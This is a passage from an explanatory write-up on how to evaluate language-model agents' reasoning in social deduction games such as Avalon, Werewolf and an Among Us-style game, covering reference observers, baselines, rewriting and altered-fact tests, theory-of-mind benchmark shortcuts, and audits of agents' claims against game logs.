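### Reference observers

A reference observer is a program that does this kind of reasoning for a whole game and shows what the available evidence supports. *CSP4SDG*, by Xu, Meng and colleagues, describes one that treats role-guessing as a constraint problem. It lists every possible assignment of roles, deletes those that contradict the record and scores the rest. A six-player Avalon game with four unique roles and two ordinary servants has 360 possible assignments, few enough for a computer to check them all.

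A language model, GPT-4.1 mini, first sorts the log into four kinds of constraint:

- Evidence fixes a role outright. In Mafia, the victim of a night kill must be an innocent bystander.
- A phenomenon narrows the options, as when a quest receives two fail cards.
- An assertion is a definite claim by a player, such as "I am Percival" or "X is evil".
- A hypothesis is something weaker, like a hint of suspicion or a vote against a proposed team.

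The first two kinds rule deals out. The other two determine the score of each deal *a* that survives:

S(a) = w_A^k × (1 + Σ w_H(h)).

Here k is the number of assertions true under the deal, w_A is a large weight, and the sum adds the small weights w_H of the hypotheses true under the deal. Dividing each score by the total of all scores converts it to a probability.

In the main version, a hypothesis's weight is its information gain, which is how much it would reduce uncertainty about roles, measured as entropy, −Σ p log p. If everyone believed it, a statement naming one of four equally likely suspects would remove two bits of uncertainty, and a statement narrowing the suspects to two would remove one bit. This weighting rewards precise statements whether or not they are honest, since a lie that names E would reduce uncertainty as much as the truth would.

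Xu and colleagues tested the program on recordings of 21 Avalon games and 44 Mafia games between people. The table gives the average probability assigned to each player's true role, leaving out four games in which a good player lied about their own role. The "public" rows use only what everyone could see, and the other rows also use what a particular role knows. The language model is GPT-4o mini, given the full chat history.

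| Game and viewpoint | Random guessing | Language model alone | Hard constraints only | All constraints |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Avalon, public | 0.27 | 0.14 | 0.28 | 0.34 |
| Avalon, Merlin | 0.40 | 0.20 | 0.63 | 0.65 |
| Avalon, servant | 0.33 | 0.13 | 0.56 | 0.60 |
| Mafia, public | 0.68 | 0.56 | 0.70 | 0.73 |
| Mafia, mafia member | 1.00 | 0.59 | 1.00 | 1.00 |

The program beat the language model from every viewpoint, but from the public one it barely beat guessing. In a much larger set of Avalon games without dialogue, its public score for six players was 0.33, against 0.28 for a language model. The public record of an ordinary game often supports no firm conclusion, so an evaluator who samples such games will mostly ask agents questions with no good answer. It is better to construct rounds, like A's, in which the evidence clearly favours someone.

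Xu and colleagues also tried GPT-4o, GPT-4.1, DeepSeek-V3 and Gemini 2.0 Flash, which did little better. They concluded that the bottleneck is conceptual rather than a lack of model capacity. But all five models date from 2024 or early 2025, and newer models have done much better than older ones in Patel's Clocktower games, so the sample is too old to support such a general conclusion.

The program's treatment of testimony is a more serious problem if it is used as a standard. The extended version of *CSP4SDG* (2025) sets w_A at 10,000, and the formula has no term for whether the speaker might be evil. In the invented round, D's statement "E is the impostor" would raise E's probability of being the impostor from 1/7 to more than 99.9%. The method's proof guarantees a small error only if all assertions are true. On average the assertions did help, presumably because most players are good and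 mostly honest. But a reference observer for detecting gullible agents can't trust assertions this much. It needs to compare how likely each statement would be from an honest player and from a liar, as A did.

One result also shows why seats need shuffling. In Mafia, the program's single best deal under hard constraints alone got 90% of roles right, although its average probability for the true roles was only 0.70. If probabilities at that level were well calibrated, accuracy could reach about 82% at most. The extended version lists the order of the data files as the only source of randomness, so the program most likely broke ties in an order that happened to follow the roles.

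#### The Bayesian Avalon agent

*Bayesian Social Deduction with Graph-Informed Language Models* (Rahimirad, Gergerli and colleagues, 2025) takes the likelihoods from data. Its agent, GRAIL, plays six-player Avalon with two evil players and no special roles. A small neural network, trained on more than 100,000 games between people with the dialogue left out, estimates how likely a player is to be evil given the teams, votes and quest results so far. A factor graph, a network linking uncertain quantities to the rules that connect them, combines the estimates and enforces the rule that exactly two players are evil.

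A language model separately reads the chat and outputs whether suspicion of each player should be higher, lower or the same. The program converts these outputs into starting probabilities of 0.5 + β, 0.5 − β and 0.5, respectively, and keeps β close to zero in early rounds, when there is little information.

Teams of four GRAIL agents won 75% of their games against four kinds of evil team, with 20 games per pairing. Teams running on DeepSeek-R1, a far larger reasoning model, won 71%, but the sample is too small for that difference to be meaningful. The ablation without language input is more informative, because agents using only the graph still won 75% of their games with the smallest model, Llama 3.1 8B, writing their messages. Plain agents running on Llama 3.1 405B did worse than those on the 70B version because the good players gave in when evil players asked to join the team.

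Three GRAIL agents and one human played on the good side against two humans on the evil side. The good side won 67% of 15 games with GRAIL and 27% of 15 games when OpenAI's o4-mini replaced it. The p-value was 0.054, so the advantage is probable but not firmly established.

GRAIL has the right structure for a reference observer but needs a few changes. Its language input should stay off, or the standard would depend on a model with the same weaknesses as the agents under test. Turning it off does lose useful information from the chat. With the language input on, GRAIL's beliefs became accurate and confident by the third round instead of the fourth or fifth, and the input made more difference against people than against other agents. The network also learned from how people vote, and language models may vote differently when they play evil roles, so the evaluator should retrain it on games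 between agents. Rahimirad and colleagues found that 2,500 to 5,000 games are enough. GRAIL's numbers are also not quite probabilities. For each player, it takes the score of the single most plausible deal in which that player is evil, while a true probability would add up the scores of all such deals. This is easy to do because a good player has only ten possible pairs of evil players to consider.

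#### Fixed rules in Secret Hitler

Comparing a language model with even a very simple program can be informative. Bauer (2026), in *Evaluating Large Language Models in a Complex Hidden Role Game*, studied Secret Hitler, in which a liberal majority tries to identify a secret fascist team and everyone votes yes or no on each proposed government. Rule-based agents matched expert human players' votes 86.7% of the time, compared with 59.7% for Llama 3.1 70B.

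Meta released that model in July 2024, so the second figure can't be used to judge the models of late 2026. An agent can also agree with experts and still be wrong, because experts get fooled too, and the rules may only encode the conventions that experts follow. With only two possible votes, voting at random would match the experts half the time, and always voting yes would match them more often if experts usually approve governments.

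### What to compare a score with

Every score needs at least three baselines. The first is chance, which depends on the seat. Merlin, a good player in Avalon, knows from the start who the evil players are. The guessing score of 0.40 in the table is calculated as if Merlin knew only Merlin's own role. Adding the names of the two evil players raises it to 0.61 before anyone has spoken, so the program's 0.65 reflects very little inference. In A's round, a random guess among the five other players is right 20% of the time, but B's alibi raises that to 25%.

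A second program should vote for whichever player the most earlier speakers have named, breaking ties at random. It uses no evidence but can still score well when the first speaker is usually right. The villagers that He and colleagues trained, who copied the Seer word for word, might be indistinguishable from this program. An agent that doesn't beat its score has shown no judgement of its own, though an equal score doesn't prove that the agent was copying.

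The reference observer's accuracy is the upper benchmark for the agent's. The observer should receive only what the agent received, since a program that knew everyone's movements would make any agent look poor. Over many rounds like A's, the observer would be right 57% of the time and a blind pick 25%. An agent that is right 41% of the time is therefore halfway between them, and reporting that is more informative than reporting 41% accuracy alone.

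Human scores are also useful when they exist. *InMind* (2025) recorded six-player Avalon games between experienced players. When good completes its quests, the evil side can still win by naming Merlin. Evil did so in 41% of the 22 games that got that far, which is better than the 25% expected from a random guess among the four good players but far from perfect.

### Testing knowledge of the rules

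An agent may vote badly because it has misunderstood the game. *CSP4SDG* appears to report such a misunderstanding. A mafia member knows who the other mafia members are, and everyone else is a bystander, so identifying the roles requires no social reasoning. In that position, GPT-4o mini still assigned a probability of only 0.59 to the true roles. Xu and colleagues attribute this to hallucination and confusion about the context.

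In Avalon, a servant that was sure of its own role but completely wrong about everyone else would score 1/6, or about 0.17. Surprisingly, none of the five models scored higher than that. Either they disregarded their own role or the prompt failed to make clear which player they were. In both cases, the large gap between the models and the constraint program is little evidence of how well the models read other players.

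A rules test should therefore come before any social scoring. It can cover what happens when a vote is tied, which moves are currently legal, and what the agent knows from its own role. It should also include some pure deduction. Rahimirad and colleagues give an example with five players, two of them evil. Two pairs with no player in common go on quests, and both quests fail. Each pair must contain one evil player, so the fifth player is good. The 8B and 70B versions of DeepSeek-R1 got this wrong, and the sample answer in the paper gives every player a probability of 0.5.

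Some questions should come in the middle of a long game, because an agent that recites the rules correctly at the start may lose track of them after forty messages. The evaluator should set the pass mark beforehand and report failures separately, since leaving out the games that went badly would inflate the scores. Counting illegal moves also helps, because an agent that often tries to vote for dead players has a problem that better social insight won't fix.

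### Familiar games

The opposite problem is an agent that knows the game too well. Rules, strategy guides and transcripts for Werewolf, Mafia and Avalon are widely available online, so models have very likely trained on them. *The Decrypto Benchmark for Multi-Agent Reasoning and Theory of Mind* lists data leakage among the faults of existing theory of mind tests, along with saturation, where scores are too high to distinguish between models.

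The leak can take two forms. First, the test games, including who was evil, may have been in the model's training data. This is a risk with public collections such as AvalonLogs, which supplied games for both reference observers. Generating new games with random roles removes the risk. Second, the model may have learned general habits, such as suspecting whoever reports the body. New games don't prevent this because the habits apply equally well to them.

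The easiest countermeasure is to rename the roles and events but keep the rules, so that the impostor becomes "the courier" and the kill becomes "a theft". If scores fall, the agent was probably relying on familiar words. Scores that don't fall are harder to interpret, because a capable model may recognise Among Us whatever names are used.

Altered rules are a stronger test because they can make the habitual answer wrong. Suppose that in A's round the impostor can kill unnoticed from an adjoining room, and A and B were next door to the victim. Being with A then no longer clears B. If the sighting of C still counts four to one, the probabilities become 1/2 for C and 1/8 each for B, D, E and F. An agent that still treats B as cleared is applying the rules it remembers instead of the ones it was given. The rules can also add a player who wins by being voted out, so that suspicious behaviour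 no longer points mainly to the impostor.

The evaluator can also vary who knows what. *Beyond Sally-Anne* (2026) tested models on a coordination game in three conditions: symmetric, asymmetric and zero-knowledge. Judging by their written reasoning, some models succeeded in the symmetric condition by using shortcuts based on word meanings or habits of behaviour. Models that did this more often tended to do worse over the three conditions combined, a difference that a single version of the game would have hidden.

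The players in *InMind* used slang such as *tiao pai* and *chong piao*, whose meaning depends on context, and an agent could misjudge the players because it didn't know these expressions. Invented role names and changed rules can also confuse it. The agent should therefore retake the rules test for each version of the game, so that a drop in its score caused by misreading the instructions isn't mistaken for evidence of memorisation.

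## Changing the wording and the evidence one at a time

In one experiment, the evaluator rewrites what the players say in the recorded rounds without changing the facts. In another, the evaluator changes a fact that decides the case and keeps every speech the same.

### Rewriting the talk

Alice can talk about Bob in many ways. The table lists four of them and how Carol, whose only evidence is what Alice says, should respond to each.

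| Change | Alice's new speech | What Carol's vote should do |
|---|---|---|
| Slang and chatter added | "ok so lol, I left Bob and Eve alone in Security, right, and I come back and Eve's dead" | Stay on Bob |
| Emotion added | "This is awful! I left Bob and Eve alone in Security, and when I came back, Eve was dead!" | Stay on Bob |
| Names swapped | "I left Dave and Eve alone in Security. When I came back, Eve was dead." | Move to Dave |
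| Certainty lowered | "I think it was Bob I left alone with Eve in Security. When I came back, Eve was dead." | Probably stay on Bob, with less confidence |

A name swap has to cover the whole round, including the log, so that Dave does everything Bob did before the swap. If Carol still votes for Bob, her vote depends on the name itself or on its place in the list of players.

A hedge changes the evidence as well as the wording, so the evaluator should test the effect of confidence with a speaker who saw nothing. If Carol admits she spent the round alone in Navigation, Dave's judgment of Bob should be the same whether she then says "it's Bob" or "it's one hundred percent Bob."

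Several rewrites of each case are better than one, because any single version may contain an odd phrase that changes the vote. A model that isn't being tested should write them, since an agent may respond differently to its own style. Someone also has to check that the rewrites keep the same facts as the original. A simple way is to list the facts in each version separately, without knowing which is the original, and compare the lists.

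### Neutral summaries of human Werewolf games

In *Beyond Survival*, Song, Huang and colleagues (2025) ran a rewriting experiment on games between people. Their dataset, WereBench, covers more than 100 hours of a Werewolf television show, with 48 players and 15 variants of the rules. Their test, WereAlign, stops a game at a decisive moment and gives a model the public record so far. Speech questions, with nine options each, ask, for example, who is lying or what a player should say next. Decision questions ask whom to vote out and which players belong to the opposing team. The correct answers are mostly based on what the winning side's most valuable player did next, but the question about the opposing team uses the true roles.

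An earlier game between language models shows the ambiguity that the experiment addresses. The Witch, who can rescue a night's victim, had saved a villager. A werewolf then claimed to be the player the Witch had saved, and the Witch believed the claim. The model playing the Witch may have lost track of the rules, or the werewolf may have persuaded it.

Song and colleagues tested each explanation with one change. The rule reminder adds a sentence or two from the rulebook before the question. Objective Speech Rewriting replaces the speeches with short neutral summaries that keep each claim, vote and speaker but drop the commands. For example, "Vote out P10" might become a report that P7 proposed voting out P10. The correct answer stays the same.

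The table gives the results on a scale from 0 to 1. Each original decision score is the average of the two decision scores in the main results.

| Model | Speech, original | Speech, rule reminder | Speech, rewritten | Decisions, original | Decisions, rule reminder | Decisions, rewritten |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5-nano | 0.317 | 0.335 | 0.318 | 0.430 | 0.420 | 0.432 |
| GPT-5-mini | 0.488 | 0.499 | 0.490 | 0.564 | 0.559 | 0.573 |
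| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0.576 | 0.588 | 0.549 | 0.496 | 0.495 | 0.529 |
| GPT-5 | 0.603 | 0.609 | 0.592 | 0.617 | 0.620 | 0.625 |
| DeepSeek V3.2-Exp | 0.602 | 0.603 | 0.608 | 0.681 | 0.677 | 0.688 |
| DeepSeek R1 | 0.614 | 0.612 | 0.580 | 0.538 | 0.524 | 0.567 |

With rewritten speeches, all six models scored higher on decisions, but four gained a point or less. Gemini 2.5 Flash and DeepSeek R1 gained about three points on decisions and lost about three on speech questions. The rule reminder helped the three weakest models a little with speech questions but slightly lowered five of the six decision scores, so forgetting the rules was probably not the main reason for bad votes.

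Song and colleagues suggest that models mistake other players' imperatives for instructions, and that rewriting helps by removing them. The results fit this explanation but support it only weakly. Over five runs on the same questions, the vote scores of most of these models had standard deviations of 0.03 to 0.07, so even a three-point gain could be partly luck. Some of the printed percentage changes also contradict the scores beside them. For GPT-5-nano's decisions after rewriting, the paper reports a 4.1% fall, but the scores rise very slightly.

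Each model also answered only one version of each question, to avoid "memory effects", so nobody can count how many answers the rewriting changed. That would have been the most useful comparison. A model that receives each prompt in a fresh session doesn't remember the previous one, so it could safely have answered both versions.

Two further conditions would make the results easier to interpret. The first is neutral rewrites at full length, which would separate the effect of brevity from that of tone. The summaries are shorter than the speeches, which averaged 390 tokens (a token is a word or part of one), so the models may have benefited from having less text to follow. The second is rewriting combined with the rule reminder, for which Song and colleagues report no results. If rewriting stopped helping once the model had the reminder, the model's errors would come less from persuasion than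 from failing to follow the game.

*CSP4SDG* hints that comprehension matters a lot. When its language model received a list of established facts and players' claims instead of the full chat, the average probability it gave to the true roles rose by 0.05 in Avalon and 0.13 in Mafia from the public viewpoint. From a mafia member's viewpoint, it rose from 0.59 to 0.89. A mafia member already knows every role, so persuasion can't have been the problem there, and much of the benefit must have come from having the facts laid out.

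### What a neutral summary can lose

Rewording a player's statement can remove evidence. Suppose somebody asks Dave where he was, and he replies, "I mean, around. Does it matter?" Summarizing this as "Dave responded to the question" loses the evasion, which "Dave gave no location" would keep. Similarly, a tidy rewrite of "Electrical, no, wait, Medbay" would leave only Medbay and drop the hesitation, which may be a sign that the player is inventing an alibi.

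This might explain why the speech scores of Gemini 2.5 Flash and DeepSeek R1 fell, because some of those questions ask the model to spot deception. Researchers could check this guess by showing both versions to experienced players. If people also do worse with the summaries, the rewriting removed evidence. The safest summaries record unanswered questions, corrections and contradictions as facts. In a scripted game, the evaluator can avoid the problem by adding hesitation at random, so that it is unrelated to anyone's role.

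The answer key is a bigger worry. In one sample question, the player is a werewolf, and the right answer is to hint that a partner should reveal himself and end the day, while publicly naming two powerful villagers as targets. The other eight plans count as equally wrong, though a good player might defend several of them. The MVP's choice may also have worked partly because of luck or able teammates.

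The votes have a similar problem. Models saw only public information, while an MVP who was the Seer also knew the results of secret checks, so a model could reason perfectly from what it had and still disagree with the MVP. A model that had learned how strong players usually talk and vote could also score well by imitating them, without working out much about this particular game.

Gemini 2.5 Pro's results also call for caution. It scored highest on the speech questions, with 0.720 to DeepSeek R1's 0.614, but Song and colleagues had used Gemini 2.5 Pro to write those questions. It came fifth at identifying the opposing team, which is scored against the true roles. It came second at matching the MVP's votes, so its lead on the speech questions may not be entirely due to having written them. Still, an evaluator who wants to measure how well agents use evidence should score them against the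 true roles or a reference observer, and treat agreement with the MVP as a measure of resemblance to good players.

### Changing a decisive fact

The companion experiment can use the round with players A to F. A was with B during the kill and saw C near the body, and D gave a confident speech accusing E without evidence. In the altered version, A sees F near the body instead, and everyone says exactly what they said before. The probabilities for C and F swap, so F now has 4/7 and C has 1/7.

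An agent that weighs the sighting should move its vote from C to F, while one that follows D will vote for E both times. Since the speeches are identical, tone can't explain a move from C to F.

The altered fact must not contradict what anyone says. If C tells the meeting "I was the one by the body" and the new log shows otherwise, C seems to be lying or mistaken, and the agent must respond to two changes. The easiest fact to alter is one that nobody mentions. As a control, the evaluator should make an equally small edit that doesn't matter, such as changing the task that C was doing. If that edit changes as many votes as the sighting does, the agent is reacting to edits in general.

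Shuffling the order of the names matters here too, because an agent that tends to pick the last name on the list could otherwise appear to follow the evidence.

### Counting flips

Accuracy is a poor way to compare two versions of a case. Suppose an agent judges 200 cases in their original and rewritten forms. In 20 cases it goes from right to wrong, and in another 20 it goes from wrong to right. Its accuracy hasn't changed, but 40 of its 200 answers have, a flip rate of 20%. Any changes from one wrong suspect to another would raise the rate further.

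Some of those answers would have changed anyway, because language models usually choose their words partly at random. The evaluator therefore also runs the original prompt twice. If 12% of answers differ between two identical runs, the rewriting accounts for the excess:

20% − 12% = 8 percentage points.

With 200 cases in each comparison, the margin of error on that excess is about plus or minus seven points. The wording probably had some effect, anywhere from negligible to fifteen points. Several hundred more cases would be worth running to narrow that range.

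Making the model always pick its most likely next word reduces the differences between identical runs, but an extra space in the prompt might still change the answer when the model rates two suspects almost equally. With this setting, trivial edits like that are a better baseline than exact repeats.

The direction of the flips matters too. If 30 answers had gone from right to wrong and only ten the other way, accuracy would have dropped by ten points. If both directions were equally likely, a split at least that uneven would occur by chance about once in 450 trials.

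Suppose an agent voted for C in 150 original cases, and the changed fact moves the sighting to F. Of those votes, 120 then go to F, ten go to E and 20 stay on C. The flip rate is 87%, but only 80% of the votes followed the evidence.

### What altered theory-of-mind tests found

Researchers who test theory of mind with written stories ran into the same difficulties earlier. In 2023, Kosinski gave several language models variations on classic false-belief stories and concluded that they could match nine-year-old children. In response, Ullman's *Large Language Models Fail on Trivial Alterations to Theory-of-Mind Tasks* (2023) made small changes to the same stories. In one story, a bag full of popcorn is labeled "chocolate", and someone who reads the label but can't see inside should expect chocolate. If the bag is transparent, she should expect popcorn. Models gave wrong answers after changes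 of this kind.

These failures don't prove that the models couldn't reason about beliefs. In *Dissecting the Ullman Variations with a SCALPEL*, Pi, Vadaparty and Bergen (2024) changed the transparent-container story bit by bit to find where models went wrong. Often the models had missed the ordinary inference that someone who sees a transparent container also recognises what is in it. An agent that ignores a changed fact in a game may likewise have missed what the fact implies, so the evaluator should try another version that states that implication.

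Newer models do much better. For *Reasoning Promotes Robustness in Theory of Mind Tasks*, De Haan, van der Putten and van Duijn (2026) wrote new stories based on Ullman's principles, because models might have trained on the published ones. Claude got full marks on ten of the 14 questions with reasoning turned on, but averaged 0.70 on the same ten without it.

GPT-5 got half marks on two of the other four questions, and every other score on those four was zero. In one story, Adu leaves a flower on a chest and goes to school, and Lin then moves it onto a suitcase. The flower is in plain view, so Adu should see it after coming home. Claude called this a "classic false belief task" and answered that Adu would look on the chest.

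De Haan and colleagues argue that the models fail because they can't represent the scene, not because they have learned a misleading pattern. Given the quoted remark, I think a misleading pattern is at least as likely an explanation.

Adding "in plain view" to the story would help show why a model answered wrongly. A model that had only failed to picture the scene should then answer correctly, while one that follows the pattern may still say that Adu will go to the chest.

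*Understanding Large Language Models*, a 2026 review, notes that GPT-4 reached human level on a collection of older false-belief tasks that its training data probably included. Partly to avoid questions that models had already seen, Chen, Wu and colleagues (2024) wrote the 2,860 questions in *ToMBench* from scratch. GPT-4 trailed people by about ten points overall but beat them on false-belief stories, which follow a strict template.

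The older kinds of question have since become too easy. *CogToM* (Tong, Yue and colleagues, 2026) tested 22 models on 46 kinds of task, and average accuracy was above 90% on many questions of the older kinds. On questions about what another person can perceive, median accuracy was only about 20%, below the 25% expected from guessing among four options.

Harder questions alone don't show why a model fails. *Social-R1* (2026) reports that o3 and DeepSeek R1 scored 87% to 88% on a simpler benchmark and below 61% on a hard version of ToMBench, where human experts scored 87%. It attributes the gap to a "shortcut illusion". But the two benchmarks contain different questions, so difficulty alone may explain the lower scores. Results from paired versions of the same story would be more convincing evidence that models rely on shortcuts.

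#### High scores without belief reasoning

Training experiments give stronger grounds for suspicion. In *Do Theory of Mind Benchmarks Need Explicit Human-like Reasoning in Language Models?*, Lu, Zhang and colleagues (2025) trained small Qwen models on 3,200 questions. Some of the test questions nest four beliefs, as in "Where does Oliver think Chloe thinks Lily thinks Avery thinks the tangerine is?" Training on correct answers alone raised the score of a model with only 0.5 billion parameters on these questions from 24% to 88%, compared with 46% for GPT-4o.

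Reinforcement learning made a 1.5-billion-parameter model's responses 88% shorter, while the model's accuracy on Hi-ToM, a benchmark of nested beliefs, rose from 41% to 79%. The model may still have tracked beliefs without writing them down, but Lu and colleagues suspected that patterns in the questions made this unnecessary.

*From Shortcuts to Reasoning* (Zhong, Lai and colleagues, 2026) found such a pattern in Hi-ToM. One can ignore most of the nesting and answer with where the object was when the first person named in the question left the scene. This rule gets 95% of all questions right, and 99% of those with three or four nested beliefs.

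Researchers found shortcuts with little effort by asking a language model to suggest some, turning each suggestion into a simple rule and scoring the rule on fresh questions. A rule counted as a shortcut if it beat the guessing baseline by at least 20 points. This method and a check for telltale wording together exposed shortcuts in four of eight benchmarks. Evaluators can do the same with game cases before they test any agent, using rules such as "vote for whoever spoke first" or "suspect the last player mentioned".

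Zhong and colleagues also made small edits that reversed the right answer, such as changing "like" to "dislike". On the benchmark OpenToM, a model trained on answers alone scored 83% on the original stories and 66% on the edited ones. A model trained by reinforcement learning to reason before answering dropped less, from 89% to 81%.

They add a consistency score, whose values match

(A + B − 1) / A,

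where A is accuracy on the original stories and B is accuracy on the edited ones. This is the smallest possible share of originally correct answers that remained correct after the edit. It comes to 59% for the model trained on answers and 79% for the one trained to reason. The largest possible shares, B / A, are 79% and 91%. The model trained to reason was therefore almost certainly more consistent, but counting the pairs directly would have given exact figures.

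The untrained model scored 45% on the original stories and 46% on the edited ones. Those two accuracies don't determine its consistency, which could have been anything from 0% to 100%.

Some failures have more to do with keeping track of events than with reasoning about other minds. *Algorithmic Primitives of Theory of Mind Benchmarks* (2026) had a model translate each story into a formal list of actions, let a program work out the resulting states, and then had the model answer from that verified record. Scores rose substantially, which suggests that some benchmarks mainly test whether a model can track events. In a game, the evaluator can give the agent a correct timeline of what it has observed. If its votes then improve sharply, poor judgement of other players may not have caused its earlier mistakes.

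### Removing a whole source

Changing one fact shows whether an agent responds to that fact. To find out how much the agent relies overall on its observations and on the conversation, the evaluator can run an ablation, removing each in turn. The table gives invented results for two agents that choose among five suspects, so random guessing is right 20% of the time.

| What the agent receives | Agent X | Agent Y |
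|---|---|---|
| Log and talk | 62% | 60% |
| Log only | 60% | 33% |
| Talk only | 35% | 58% |
| Neither | 20% | 20% |

"Log" here means the agent's own observations, not the complete record. The two agents look equally good in ordinary play. Removing the talk lowers X's score by two points and Y's by 27, while removing the log lowers X's by 27 and Y's by two.

The effect of each source depends on whether the agent also has the other. For X, talk adds 15 points when X has nothing else and two points when X also has the log, presumably because much of what the players say repeats what X has already seen. So a small loss after removing a source doesn't prove that the agent ignored it.

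Y's results don't prove that it copies, though they look bad. The speeches contain real sightings, so an agent might reach 58% by carefully comparing everyone's alibis. It might also do so by voting with the most confident speaker, if confident speakers are usually right. The rewriting test can distinguish these strategies by presenting the same claims in flat prose. If Y's score then falls sharply, it was relying on style.

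If Y's score holds when it is given a neutral summary, Y was using the content, but that content still includes any accusations made without evidence. The evaluator then has to keep an accusation and remove its support, for example by having Alice name Bob but admit that she saw nobody. The table does show that Y makes poor use of its own observations, since X gets almost twice as many cases right from the same log.

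The row with neither source is a check on the test. If an agent scores 30% there, something else in the prompt, such as the order of names, reveals the answer. Removing the conversation also makes the prompt much shorter. The evaluator can correct for this by adding unrelated messages of the same length.

#### Werewolf without discussion

The SocialGym researchers tested part of this design by replaying four of their games without the discussion phase, leaving the other rules unchanged. In Werewolf, the Seer still voted for a werewolf 60% of the time, because it had its own secret checks. The other villagers' rate fell from 53% to 40%, about the same as the 41% expected from random voting.

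This result is expected from sensible villagers, who have no other evidence about the werewolves, but also from villagers who repeat whatever the Seer says. Removing the discussion also took away the models' chance to write out their reasoning before voting, which, as He and colleagues point out, may have caused some of the drop. Giving each player a private space to think would separate this effect from the effect of losing the discussion itself.

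#### SocialGrid

*SocialGrid* corresponds to the "log only" row because its players never discuss anything. In its main tests, five crew members and two impostors moved around a grid, and each agent voted based on what it had seen. The six models had 14 to 120 billion parameters. Crew members picked an impostor in 29.9% of their votes, while a random choice among the six other players would be right 33% of the time. Adding rooms made navigation harder but left voting about the same, so getting lost was probably not the main cause of the poor voting.

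*SocialGrid* attributes this to poor social reasoning, but there are reasons to read the result more narrowly. All the models tested were open models well behind the best models of late 2026, and the researchers set reasoning effort to "low" for GPT-OSS and to "none" for the DeepSeek and Qwen models. Claude scored lower on the altered stories when it didn't use reasoning, which suggests that these settings could matter a great deal.

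The agents may also have had little evidence to reason from. Each could see only four tiles in any direction, and they cited something concrete, such as witnessing a kill, in only about one vote in eight. Those votes were right about half the time. Without a reference observer, nobody knows how well a perfect reasoner would have done on the other votes.

It is also unclear how much of the shallow reasoning came from the agents themselves. The researchers found that 63% of votes relied on weak cues such as "erratic movement". But their voting prompt listed erratic movement and closeness to a body as suspicious behaviour, so the agents were partly following instructions.

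The 33% baseline applies only while all seven players are alive. A random vote is right 40% of the time after one crew member dies, and 50% after two. The 29.9% figure should look even worse against these higher baselines, but an appendix gives overall accuracies of 40.2% and 43.1% for the crew's 64,184 votes. These figures are hard to reconcile, and they support little more than the conclusion that the crew's voting was not clearly better than chance.

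The trust ratings have the opposite problem: their baseline is too easy. Each agent rated how likely every other player was to be crew, and the researchers averaged the squared gap between each rating and the truth, so lower scores are better. Most models scored near 0.33, which is what random numbers between 0 and 1 would score. That is worse than the 0.25 an agent would get by answering 0.5 every time.

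Running a reference observer on the saved games would make the result much easier to interpret. If the observer also picked an impostor only a third of the time, the game would have given the crew too little evidence. If it did much better, the models would have missed evidence available to them.

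## Checking what agents say against what they saw

The agents in *SocialGrid* could only vote. Agents that also talk make claims about where they were and whom they met, which the evaluator can check against the log. Yuan and colleagues designed their six-player game, QUACK, around this check.

### The audit, step by step

QUACK runs in short time steps called ticks, on a map of ten rooms. The software saves every player's position at every tick, so the audit can rebuild each player's path, including rooms the player only passed through. After a meeting, the game moves the survivors to random rooms. The log records these moves too, because otherwise players would seem to have jumped across the map.

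A language model, GPT-5.5 in the main results, then splits each speech into separate claims. A claim can state a location or route, report a sighting, describe an activity, or accuse or defend another player. The model is prompted to leave out anything too vague to check, such as Carol's remark that Bob had been "acting weird".

Most claims include a time phrase, such as "when I found the body", which the program converts into a range of ticks. This conversion is easy to get wrong. Suppose Alice was with Bob from tick 3 to tick 6 and says, "I was with Bob at the start." Her claim is true if "the start" covers the first five ticks and false if it covers only the first two.

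After extraction, the audit uses only fixed rules. A location claim requires that the player was in the named room during the stated period. A route must list the rooms in the right order, and a sighting requires that the two players could see each other. Each claim gets one of five verdicts, shown here with hypothetical claims by Dave.

| Verdict | Dave's claim | What the log shows |
|---|---|---|
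| True | "I went through Medbay." | Dave was in Medbay at tick 4. |
| False | "I saw Eve in Storage just now." | Eve died six ticks earlier. |
| Wrong room | "I was doing a task in Medbay." | Dave was doing a task, but in Weapons. |
| Near miss | "I was in Medbay the whole time." | Dave spent three of the 12 ticks there. |
| Unverifiable | "I was in Oxygen earlier." | Nothing settles which period Dave means. |

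To validate the audit, a person checked 200 random claims and found both the extraction and the verdict correct for 199 of them. A person also listed every claim in 20 speeches, and the extractor had found 220 of the 223.

### What the audit found

In a third of Yuan and colleagues' 270 games, all six players ran on the same model. In the rest, one model played the crew and another played the impostor.

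| Model playing the crew | Games won | False location and sighting claims | Accuser had direct observation | Another player had named the target | Neither |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 74.4% | 11.5% | 41.8% | 48.6% | 9.6% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 71.1% | 17.3% | 47.0% | 40.8% | 12.2% |
| GPT-5.5 | 81.1% | 16.4% | 45.1% | 42.8% | 12.1% |
| All games | 75.6% | 15.1% | 45.0% | 43.4% | 11.5% |

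The last three columns break down the accusations. In the abstract, Yuan and colleagues attribute the 15.1% to "even the strongest agent", but that figure is the average across all crews.

Crew members have little reason to lie, so their false claims are probably mostly memory errors. In one game, a crew member described seeing Diana leave Security for Weapons at tick 4, although Diana was already dead. Some false claims may also originate with another player. A location claim can concern any player, so a crew member who accurately repeats the impostor's false alibi could get a "false" verdict.

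GPT-5.5's crews won most often, but about one in six of their checkable location and sighting claims was false. In their games against Claude impostors, they won 93.3% of the time and 16.2% of accusations had neither kind of support, both the highest rates of the nine pairings. These errors don't prove that the crews judged badly. A mistake about who was in Storage may not affect the vote, and Claude was a weak impostor, winning only 13.3% of its games in that role.

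The players in these games received a text summary and pictures of the map and their surroundings. Yuan and colleagues also ran 30 all-GPT-5.5 games without the pictures, using the same random seeds as 30 games with them. Without the pictures, the share of location and sighting claims that were false rose from 12.4% to 17.4%, while the share of accusations with neither kind of support fell from 10.9% to 7.5%. The crew won 24 games without the pictures and 23 with them.

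The pictures may have helped the agents remember where things happened, but 30 games are too few to be sure. The 95% confidence interval for the 12.4% alone runs from 9.0% to 15.9%. Removing the pictures didn't reduce the false claims, so misread pictures are unlikely to be the main cause.

### How far to trust the percentages

The figures appear less precise than the near-perfect human validation suggests, because they change with the extractor. When Claude Opus 4.7 extracted the claims from the same 30 all-GPT-5.5 games, claims per game rose from 60.4 to 71.6 and the false share of location and sighting claims rose from 12.4% to 21.4%. That nine-point increase is larger than the gap between the best and worst crews in the table.

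Claude may have found real errors that GPT-5.5 missed, or it may have misread some of the speeches. A person would have to check the extra claims to find out. The division of accusations into three kinds hardly changed, so those figures seem more reliable. An evaluator could routinely run two extractors and have a person check the claims that get different verdicts.

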